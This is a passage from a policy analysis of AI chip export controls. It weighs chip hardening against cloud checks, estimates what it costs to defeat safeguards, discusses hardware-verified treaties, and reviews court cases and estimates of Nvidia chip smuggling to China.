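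Raising the starting cost of tampering from 30 to 40 adds less than 3% to the large evader's total bill, because it can rent and smuggle a little more instead. The effect is larger if the evader refuses to pay more than 36 for any unit, because it then loses the 6 units it would have got by tampering and ends up with 12% less computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similarly modest claim that location checks, periodic authorization and physical tamper resistance reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work but do not replace export controls.

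### When the government doesn't know which route is cheapest

Suppose tampering costs an evader 30, and the cheapest other route costs 10 with a probability of 60% or 40 with a probability of 40%. Spending $150 million to raise the cost of tampering to 40 would raise the evader's cost by nothing in the first case and by 10 in the second, or by 4 on average. A government that could learn which case it was in before spending would save the $150 million 60% of the time.

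In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) asked when it is rational to wait in this way, using their 2009 model of computer security. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and can block each at a known price, but can only estimate what each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest attack still open and goes ahead only if it is profitable. In their numerical example, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after it $1,000 more. The defender either chooses all its defenses at the start or can add more after seeing which attacks occur.

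| Error in the defender's estimates | One chance to defend: defenses bought | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending | Later additions allowed: defenses bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

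A defender who can buy defenses only once buys an extra one when the error is small, in case it has misjudged the order of the weak links. When the error is larger, it gives up on defending because it can't tell which defenses would matter. A defender who can add defenses later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return because the attacks reveal the weak links.

For chip controls, this supports spending on cloud checks and investigations now, and hardening chips only when evaders start to break them. But the comparison has limits. Each attack in the example costs the defender 2.5% of the asset's value and reveals how it was done, whereas a government may never learn that an evader trained a model on rented servers, and can't undo the training if it does. Böhme and Moore also left out harm to the public, which export controls exist to prevent. And when they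 added large upfront costs, which chip hardening also has, a moderately uncertain defender did best to buy more protection at the start.

Some spending reduces the defender's uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to the security work that software companies do before releasing a product, which raises the attacker's costs and also shows the defender where the weaknesses are. The equivalent for chips would be to pay experts to attack them before export. That costs far less than hardening every chip, and it would help estimate the starting cost of tampering, the number that mattered most in the previous section's example.

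A government may also be unsure what evaders want. A startup may look for the cheapest rental, while a military laboratory may pay more for chips that no foreign company can watch or switch off. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender against terrorism who doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. The attacker sees the defenses and picks the target with the highest value multiplied by the chance of success. Protecting one target pushes attacks toward the others, so a target can be "too secure". Bier showed that the defender can sometimes gain by weakening a target's protection, even if this saves no money.

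For chips, suppose that only governed chips are left to smuggle, and that an evader that gets its own chips does 10 units of harm, while one that rents them through the cloud does 2. Cloud evasion succeeds 60% of the time, or 20% with strict checks. Smuggling and breaking a chip succeeds 40% of the time, or 5% if the chip is hardened. The table shows the expected harm from two kinds of evader.

| Government buys | Evader values owned and rented chips equally | Evader values owned chips twice as much |
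|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 (rents) | 4 (smuggles) |
| Cloud checks | 4 (smuggles) | 4 (smuggles) |
| Hardening | 1.2 (rents) | 1.2 (rents) |
| Both | 0.4 (rents) | 0.4 (rents) |

Against the first kind of evader, cloud checks alone do more harm than good and hardening alone does nothing, but together they cut the harm by two thirds. Hardening alone helps against the second kind. If a quarter of evaders are of that kind, it reduces the average harm from 1.9 to 1.2, although most evaders would rent either way. In the strict model, the government only wants evasion to be expensive, so it has no reason to prefer one route to another. If some routes do more harm than others, hardening can be worth buying before tampering is anyone's cheapest option.

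Bier's results also show that when targets look alike to the defender, the chance of an attack on any one of them falls as their number grows, and beyond some number none is worth protecting. Suppose diverting a shipment of chips does $50 million of harm, and a check thorough enough to keep a smuggler from using a reseller costs $100,000. Checking every reseller is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 500. A safeguard inside the chip stays with it through every reseller and costs the same however many resellers there are, provided that smugglers can't get chips without it.

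Bier's model also covers attackers who may choose not to attack. As their alternative to attacking improves, the best level of defense first rises, because defenses now deter some attackers, and then falls, because few would have attacked anyway. For a Chinese buyer, the alternative to evasion is a chip made in China, so improvements in Huawei's chips could make hardening more valuable for a time and then of little value. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), who published the full model, reached the same result about this alternative. They also found that the defender does better when one authority allocates the whole budget. Bier pointed out that a national government may not behave like a single authority, since each agency tends to count only the costs and benefits in its own field.

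### Chips designed now protect later

Chip hardening takes so long that a government can't compare it with the evasion routes open today. Ansari cites an estimate that hardened chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began at the start of 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Suppose hardening takes six years, tampering costs 30, and the cheapest other route costs 10 now. If enforcement raises that route's cost by 3 a year, it will reach 30 in just under seven years, so hardening that starts now will be ready shortly before evaders turn to tampering. If the government waits until they do, hardened chips will arrive in year 13, and evaders will have paid 30 for six years while the other route's cost rose to nearly 49. But if that cost rises by only 1 a year, it will take 20 years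 to reach 30, and starting now would be far too early. When to start therefore depends on how fast enforcement is expected to raise the other route's cost.

Starting the design work without committing to production risks less money. Suppose design takes two years and $30 million, production and spread take four more years, and the chance that hardening will be needed is 40%. Designing early then has a 60% chance of wasting the $30 million, an expected loss of $18 million. It also has a 40% chance of shortening the wait for hardened chips from six years to four, an expected saving of 0.8 years. Ignoring interest, early design is worth it if each year without hardened chips, when they are needed, would do more than $22.5 million of damage.

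Delay also adds to the stock of chips that lack safeguards, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a two-year delay leaves four times as many ungoverned chips. Whatever the delay, though, ungoverned chips will be only a sixteenth of the total four years after governed chips arrive. The number of ungoverned chips matters to an evader who needs a fixed amount of computing power, but their share matters more to one who wants to keep up with the leading laboratories, so hardening works sooner against the more ambitious evader.

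Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue for starting research as soon as possible so that the technology is ready when governments need it. Their proposal, flexHEG, puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what goes in and out. The second processor could, for instance, require an update every three months and block the chip if it doesn't get one. Its rules can change after the chip has been sold, so a government would not have to decide in 2027 what limit it will want in 2034. The government would still have to get the enclosure right before the chip is exported, because an update can't strengthen a physical barrier around a chip that is already abroad.

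Hardening may also come too late. Ansari warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies and countries dominate chip manufacturing, and that this period may be over by the time the controls are developed. If Chinese factories could supply enough good chips by 2034, hardening American chips would block a route that evaders no longer needed.

### Selling more chips lawfully

A hardened chip may be worth its cost even if it never stops an evader. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield suggests that countries could sell chips with limited networking to states they would not sell ordinary chips to. If a buyer diverted a batch, the seller could switch off the signal the chips need to operate.

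Suppose hardening costs a chipmaker $300 million to develop and $200 for each of the 2 million chips it sells, or $700 million in all. If hardening gets it permission to sell an extra 100,000 chips at a profit of $10,000 each, it earns $1 billion and comes out $300 million ahead. It breaks even at 70,000 extra chips. This calculation doesn't depend on evaders' costs, which is why Burga and CNAS want to use market access to get chipmakers to pay for the technology.

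The effect on security is less simple, because every additional export gives its buyer a chip to break. If renting in the cloud costs an evader 5 and the newly exported chips cost 8 to obtain and break, the exports don't make evasion cheaper. If the chips cost 4, they do. The cheaper the other routes are, the less protection a chip needs before a government can allow its export without making evasion easier. This favors early sales of moderately hardened chips, but the government can't recall them. If it later raises the cost of the cloud and smuggling to 20, those chips will still cost 8 to obtain and break. The buyer also gains whatever computing power the license allows, which may itself help a rival.

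### Verifying a treaty

The flexHEG proposal was written mainly for agreements between states. Rival governments may be willing to limit risky AI development if they can be sure the others will too, but ordinary inspections would expose commercial and military secrets, and there is no inspector all the major powers would trust. Petrie and colleagues propose using the device in place of an inspector. The second processor could certify that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

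A government that signs such a treaty wants to prove that it is complying. The hardware gives it a way to do so, a benefit the minimum-cost model leaves out. The model applies again if a government intends to cheat, since it too will look for the cheapest way. It can break governed chips, secretly make new chips without the mechanism, or use old ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, acknowledge this and list stockpiles of ordinary chips among the main threats to their scheme. They propose registering chip factories, chips and data centers, and having national intelligence agencies look for violations.

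How well that would work depends on how much computing power a state can hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly detect unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100e, but cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. An H100's TPP of 15,832 corresponds to about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is 30 times the training computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and even 10,000 H100s would reach three times that threshold. A state could therefore exceed a similar treaty limit on hidden chips without breaking a governed chip.

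Other work on treaties also relies on both people and chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines tamper-proofed chips with intelligence work to find data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. It warns that these methods may miss training spread over many small clusters, which is increasingly feasible, and suggests catching it with whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for dedicated tracking of chips that smugglers have already sold, and says the security of current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state.

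The protection that a treaty needs also depends on what the cheater is after. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. A cheater who slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production would have a 63% chance of being caught at this stage, and one who needed 10,000 for a large training run would almost certainly be caught. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which the test would have a one in a thousand chance of catching. Ansari argues that the right standard for governance hardware is tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Tamper evidence would be enough against large-scale cheating at sites that inspectors visit, but it wouldn't stop a thief who needed to succeed only once.

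Chip hardening that the United States funds to enforce export controls would not automatically serve a treaty with China. Aarne and Petrie note that cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in encryption standards, and that a hidden flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot. They suggest that rival states design the parts together, or that each side build its own security processor, with every device locking down if the two processors disagree. Petrie and colleagues expect funding for some of the early components to come from export controls. A government that counts the treaty among the benefits of chip hardening should therefore count the cost of redesigning the chip so that rivals will trust it.

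Some agreements could work without finding every old chip. Aarne and Petrie point out that ungoverned stockpiles don't matter if the aim is only to show what particular machines are doing, such as proving that a declared data center is not training a forbidden model. They add that most real policy goals require some assurance that the other side isn't doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

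## Engineering evidence: what it costs to defeat safeguards on a chip

To budget for chip hardening, a government needs to know what tampering already costs evaders, which was the most important number in the earlier invented example. Security engineers have written a good deal about governed AI chips since 2024, but this work consists mostly of designs, goals and judgments about attackers, with few measured prices.

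### Opening every chip at once, or one at a time

Some safeguards fail all at once, and the cost of finding the flaw is then spread, as noted earlier, over all the chips the evader has. Other safeguards fail one chip at a time, because the evader has to alter the hardware physically and then start again on the next chip. Most attacks involve some of both. If the one-time cost is F, the extra cost for each chip is v, and the evader has N chips, then

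cost per chip = F/N + v

Suppose a software lock costs $20 million to crack and $100 a chip after that. A physical seal takes $5 million of laboratory work to understand, and then $20,000 of labor and equipment for each chip. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

| Chips the evader has | Cost per chip of defeating the software lock | Cost per chip of defeating the physical seal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,100 | $70,000 |
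| 1,000 | $20,100 | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,100 | $20,500 |
| 100,000 | $300 | $20,050 |

An H100 costs roughly $25,000 to $30,000, so a startup with 100 chips would be foolish to attack either safeguard. A state with 100,000 chips could crack the software lock for about 1% of what the chips cost. The software lock is the stronger safeguard only against evaders with fewer than about 750 chips, so a government needs a rough idea of how many chips its evaders hold to rank the two.

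Safeguards may also deter small buyers less than the table suggests, because whoever pays the $20 million can sell the method. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering part of the flexHEG proposal, lists buying information about flaws in firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) among the ways a company might get around domestic rules. If 50 buyers with 200 chips each share the bill, each pays $2,100 a chip, the same as one buyer with 10,000 chips. The cost of physical work can't be shared this way, because somebody has to do it on every chip.

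Researchers sometimes find flaws that affect a whole product line. Ansari treats the history of Intel's SGX, which walls off a private area inside a processor, as a warning because researchers found one weakness after another in it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mechanisms built into AI chips will probably also have design flaws that nobody can repair unless there is a major effort to prevent this, especially if the mechanisms are complex. That effort might include replacing the insecure chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

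A firmware flaw is less serious, because the manufacturer can fix it. An evader would not install the fix voluntarily, but the flexHEG design can block chips that miss regular updates. If every fix arrived within three months, the evader in the example would need a new $20 million flaw four times a year. With 10,000 chips, that comes to $8,000 per chip every year instead of $2,000 once. But the manufacturer has to learn of each flaw first, and the fix does not help if the flaw lets the evader skip the license check.

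Evaders can defeat some safeguards without touching the chip. A bandwidth cap works only if training a leading model requires fast links among thousands of chips. Ansari cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth, and reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods will keep working for leading models as those models advance. If they do, evaders can get around the cap even on a tamper-resistant chip, and their one-time cost will be small because the methods are already published.

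### The record of physical protection

Attackers have had decades to work on the sealed enclosures that protect cryptographic processors, such as those that store banks' secret keys. At the time of Petrie and Aarne's report, four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne do not know how the four would fare against a state-backed attacker, partly because manufacturers keep the details of the protection secret.

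AI chips are harder to seal. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so any enclosure has to let coolant or air through, as well as very fast data connections. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) named both as obstacles and found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Repairs are another difficulty, because technicians can't easily service a machine that destroys itself when opened. Petrie and Aarne point to Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

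RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance, which Ansari quotes, concluded that the security features of the H100, an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI, were meant for cloud customers who share machines and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND wanted more research on whether such mechanisms could stay secure in an adversary's hands. Two years later, Ansari still described a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial security and security that would withstand an attack by a state.

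Protection can also weaken with age. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that some kinds of hardware attack are becoming easier and that methods of extracting information from chips continue to improve. Larger and more complex chips make it harder for an attacker to find the right part of the chip, but they also make tampering harder to detect. If opening a chip costs $20,000 on the day of its export and the cost falls by a fifth every year, it will cost about $6,600 after five years, and the exporter cannot change the enclosure in the meantime.

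### Attackers by tier

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers by their resources.

| Tier | Likely attacks | What a safeguard has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding license costs or reporting | Mostly on software and firmware | Make evasion more expensive than compliance |
| Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips, with equipment on the open market | Make evasion more expensive than compliance |
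| States with specialized laboratories | Physical alteration of chips, or weaknesses planted during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find later |

Ansari thinks that existing techniques can in principle deal with the commercial tier, if chipmakers enforce them properly. No chip is tamper-proof, so it is useful that the scheme assesses security against a particular attacker. But the standard of making tampering "more expensive than compliance" suits some evasion routes better than others. A data center in Malaysia that lawfully holds its chips but wants more from them than its license allows can always comply instead, so the cost of complying is the right comparison. A buyer whom the rules forbid to have the chips has no lawful option, so it will compare the cost of tampering with that of its next cheapest route, such as renting servers or smuggling chips without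 safeguards. The cost of defeating a mechanism may therefore be high enough to deter the Malaysian company but too low, or higher than necessary, to deter the forbidden buyer.

The standard for states has a similar gap. Inspectors can find evidence of tampering by examining chips, cutting open a sample, or noticing discrepancies in a registry. These methods help little when diverted chips are in a data center that inspectors can't enter. A registry might show that the chips are missing, but the evader would still have them.

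CNAS, like Petrie and Aarne, classifies attackers partly by whether they have to hide. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that breaks domestic rules to confide in a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. (Dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known cases.) A state secretly cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of people, and one that had openly broken its commitments might assign thousands of experts to finding flaws. A state-backed evader with diverted chips in China is closest to the open violator, although it did hide the smuggling. It can run a laboratory for years, limited only by money, equipment and skill.

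### Can a state open thousands of chips?

Ansari argues that physical attacks do not scale, and that altering or probing thousands of chips individually is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors", but gives no cost estimate. Ansari considers the more serious danger from a state to be a weakness planted during design, packaging or manufacture, which would be present in an entire production run. The evader would then face a one-time cost again, rather than a cost per chip. For example, if planting the weakness cost $200 million and the evader later obtained 100,000 of the chips, the attack would cost $2,000 per chip.

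Petrie and Aarne are less confident that physical attacks would stay small in scale. They write that a state that found a weakness in the hardware could develop a systematic process for disabling the safeguards. Whether this would work on many chips depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. They judge from the public literature that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per additional device is hard to estimate.

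A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose skilled laboratory work costs $200 an hour, equipment included. If each chip takes 20 hours, 10,000 chips take about 100 person-years and cost $40 million, or $4,000 a chip, a small expense for a state. If each chip takes 1,000 hours, the total is 5,000 person-years and $2 billion, or $200,000 a chip, and Ansari is right. The disagreement is therefore mostly about hours per chip, and neither work gives a figure for that.

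Failed attempts raise the cost of each usable chip. If the evader pays $25,000 for a chip and $4,000 to work on it, and half of the attempts ruin the chip, each usable chip costs $58,000. If nine in ten attempts ruin it, each costs $290,000. This is the best argument for enclosures that destroy the chip when tampered with. They may not keep a state out, but each failed attempt destroys one of its scarce chips.

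The cost per chip also depends on how many chips each barrier protects. Petrie and Aarne note that an enclosure around a whole rack of servers would be quicker to design than one fitted to each chip, but that an attacker who opened it could reach every chip inside. If breaking in costs $200,000 and the enclosure holds 72 chips, as many as one of Nvidia's current racks, the attacker pays about $2,800 a chip.

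*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of tiny security circuits on every chip. Each controls a small but essential part of the chip's operation and stops working unless it receives a fresh license. An evader would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts they control, and repeat the work on every chip. A circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion.

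The main threat Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Chips that could only just withstand this project would cost it $100,000 each to unlock, about four times the price of an H100. If the project had 1 million chips and could spread the same $1 billion over all of them, the cost would be only $1,000 each. The design is supposed to prevent this by requiring most of the work to be repeated for each chip. The $1 billion is a design specification, and no one has yet tried to break a finished chip.

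Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once each circuit has its own defenses, because such defenses take up so much space in smartcards and payment terminals. That may be right, but even circuits five times as large would occupy only 2.5% of the chip. They would also use more power and take more design work. The harder problem is that some attacks would still need to be paid for only once to defeat many chips. For example, someone who stole the secret key that signs the licenses could unlock every chip that relied on it. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to approve each signature. Chips could also carry several types of circuit, so that a single flaw would not defeat every circuit.

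### What hardened designs would cost, and when they would be ready

Estimates of the work needed to build better protection are more plentiful than estimates of the work needed to defeat it.

| Work | Time | Effort or money | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened security features on leading AI chips | 18 months to 4 years | Not priced | CNAS |
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 10 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
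| Open-source security processor | Not stated | 12 to 44 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Complete flexHEG system by an outside group | 2 to 4 years if it is easy to integrate | $10 million to $100 million | Petrie and Aarne |
| flexHEG built into chips that then displace older ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Not priced | Petrie and Aarne |

The research would cost $10 million to $100 million, less than the hypothetical $200 million upfront cost in an earlier example. But it would not produce the protection a smuggled chip needs, because the enclosure in Petrie and Aarne's plan only has to show that someone has tampered with it. They suggest that an enclosure able to withstand an openly hostile state might become a separate project, and that governments with access to classified research could be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

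Petrie and Aarne also give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models from theft. This could save a government money, but protecting a model from theft differs from enforcing export controls. A company guarding its model wants the protection to work and keeps the chip in a building with locks and cameras. A smuggled chip has to withstand attacks by its own owner, without any outside protection.

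Most of the expense would come after the research. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support at the top. An extra 5% on a $30,000 chip is $1,500, or $6 billion across 4 million chips. That would be at least 60 times the research budget, and whether buyers, chipmakers or taxpayers paid it would be a political choice. Some safeguards would also reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the H100's fast links to other chips would use about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%, unless chipmakers added dedicated circuits for it.

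Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years includes one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier work. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the second stage would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The later date matches the latest date implied by Ansari's figures, while the earlier date is almost two years before Ansari's earliest. The estimate for the second stage is based on the stock of AI chips growing as fast as it has lately. If growth slows, older chips will remain useful for longer.

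In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne hoped a system would be ready for large-scale use by 2027. A year later Ansari rated flexHEG, hardware off-switches and counters that limit a chip's total computation as needing research and development, a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Burga recommends staggering compliance deadlines because some mechanisms may need years of work to be secure.

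### The price nobody has measured

The estimates above cover the cost of building protection, but dividing a budget also requires knowing the cost of defeating it. Petrie and Aarne decline to guess, Ansari gives a judgment without a number, and Petrie gives a target. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against attackers as capable as states, cost, and lead time among the problems that need more work. A government could not tell from these works whether unlocking a hardened chip would cost a state $4,000 or $200,000. At $4,000, tampering might soon become the cheapest route as enforcement made smuggling and cloud rental more expensive, while at $200,000, further hardening could probably wait.

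The test attacks suggested earlier could narrow that range. In 2024 CNAS recommended a federal program of such attacks and a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips. The first success mostly shows the one-time cost, so to help set a budget, the testers should go on to open dozens more chips and record the hours spent and how many chips they ruined.

Suppose a team spends $3 million to open its first chip, then works on 50 more at $6,000 each and ruins ten of them. The work costs $7,500 for each of the 40 usable chips, and the ruined chips, at $25,000 each, add $6,250. An evader that unlocked 10,000 chips would then pay about $14,000 per chip, including a share of the $3 million, and one that unlocked 100 would pay about $44,000. The government would have reason to publish the costs but keep the method secret, since publishing the method would save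 every evader the $3 million.

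## Trade and court records: how chips are smuggled and at what price

The price of a smuggled chip is partly known, unlike the cost of breaking a hardened one, because reporters and investigators have learned what some smugglers charge. An evader will compare the two costs, so the price of a smuggled chip gives a rough idea of how much tamper protection is currently worth buying. The evidence comes from court papers, customs statistics and interviews with Chinese dealers. It is patchy because prosecutors know mainly about the smugglers they caught, and reporters about the dealers who agreed to talk.

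### The Super Micro case

The largest American case so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert its servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

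According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and delivered them to the company through its facilities in Taiwan. The company then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, or about 5% of the revenue of Super Micro, the manufacturer, in that period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

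The $2.5 billion covers everything the front company bought, and some of it may never have reached China. Prosecutors quantify the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. They also allege that most of the company's orders ended up there, because it had no way to store or use so many machines.

The servers had already left when Super Micro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department checked on them. For an audit in August 2025, prosecutors say, the defendants set up thousands of non-working dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them to the dummies. A surveillance camera in the warehouse filmed them doing it.

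Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea establishes that someone diverted servers and that he helped, but Liaw's role and the $2.5 billion total are still allegations.

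### Smaller cases

In October 2025, a Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They used shipping paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. They received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

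Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation, and those charges are still allegations. Workers for one of them, Fanyue Gong, allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on chips in American warehouses with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers allegedly listed the chips as generic computer parts. The other man, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped invent a story to get back goods that officers had detained.

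The second case involves Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. A November 2025 indictment, described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), accuses four people of using the company as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments carrying 400 A100s allegedly arrived. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors would still have to prove these charges in court.

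A later case includes an invoice, which the others lack. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites an order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. That is roughly $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. Soon after the servers reached Kuala Lumpur, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China.

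None of these accounts mentions anyone defeating a safeguard on a chip. The smugglers had to get past a supplier's questions, a customs form, a label and, in the Super Micro case, an inspector. A press release might omit a technical detail, but there were probably no safeguards to defeat, because chips sold in those years did not report their location or limit their use. Stronger tamper resistance would have added nothing to these smugglers' costs. A location check might have raised them, since a dummy server with a genuine sticker can't produce a genuine chip's reply.

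### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. These figures exclude overseas servers that Chinese companies rent.

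Epoch counted smuggled chips in two ways, as they left lawful supply chains and as they came up for sale in China. Each smuggled chip should appear in both counts, so the totals should agree.

For the first count, Epoch added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for half of that. Another 111,000 H100e come from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in the company's data centers. The remaining ten cases contribute about 30,000 H100e, so nine tenths of the total comes from two cases that no court has fully tested.

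Epoch then simulated the total many times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random. It assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and that public reporting was about 80% accurate. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that is discovered, which had a median of about 25%. This count came to 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

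The detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light, affects this estimate more than any other input. Taking the middle value for each of the big cases reduces the alleged total to about 190,000 H100e, and assuming 80% accuracy reduces it to about 153,000. Dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives roughly 610,000, close to Epoch's median. A rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000, which together span almost all of Epoch's range. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25% and 33%. It gives the upper limit for chips as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

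A high detection rate is more plausible than it may seem, because customs officers who miss a shipment can still learn of it years later, when investigators catch the ring and read its records. Detection in Epoch's sense is therefore a poor guide to how many shipments officers stop, which is what raises a smuggler's costs.

The second count used interviews with dealers in China, where selling controlled chips is legal. Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 a year, but Epoch's totals are higher because a few very large dealers raise the average. Epoch raised its upper limit on sales per dealer for the months in 2025 when the United States banned the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one dealer had sold almost $400 million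 of chips in that time. It also assumed about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. The resulting estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch averaged the two counts, giving more weight to the first. The lower limit of the combined estimate, 290,000, is higher than the lower limit of either count alone. Averaging can narrow a range like this, but the narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two counts are unrelated. Five deals appear in both of Epoch's tables, and Super Micro's servers may be among those that the Financial Times found on sale, so the true range is probably wider than the one Epoch published.

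Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025. Epoch compared the figures (90% intervals in brackets).

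| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 |
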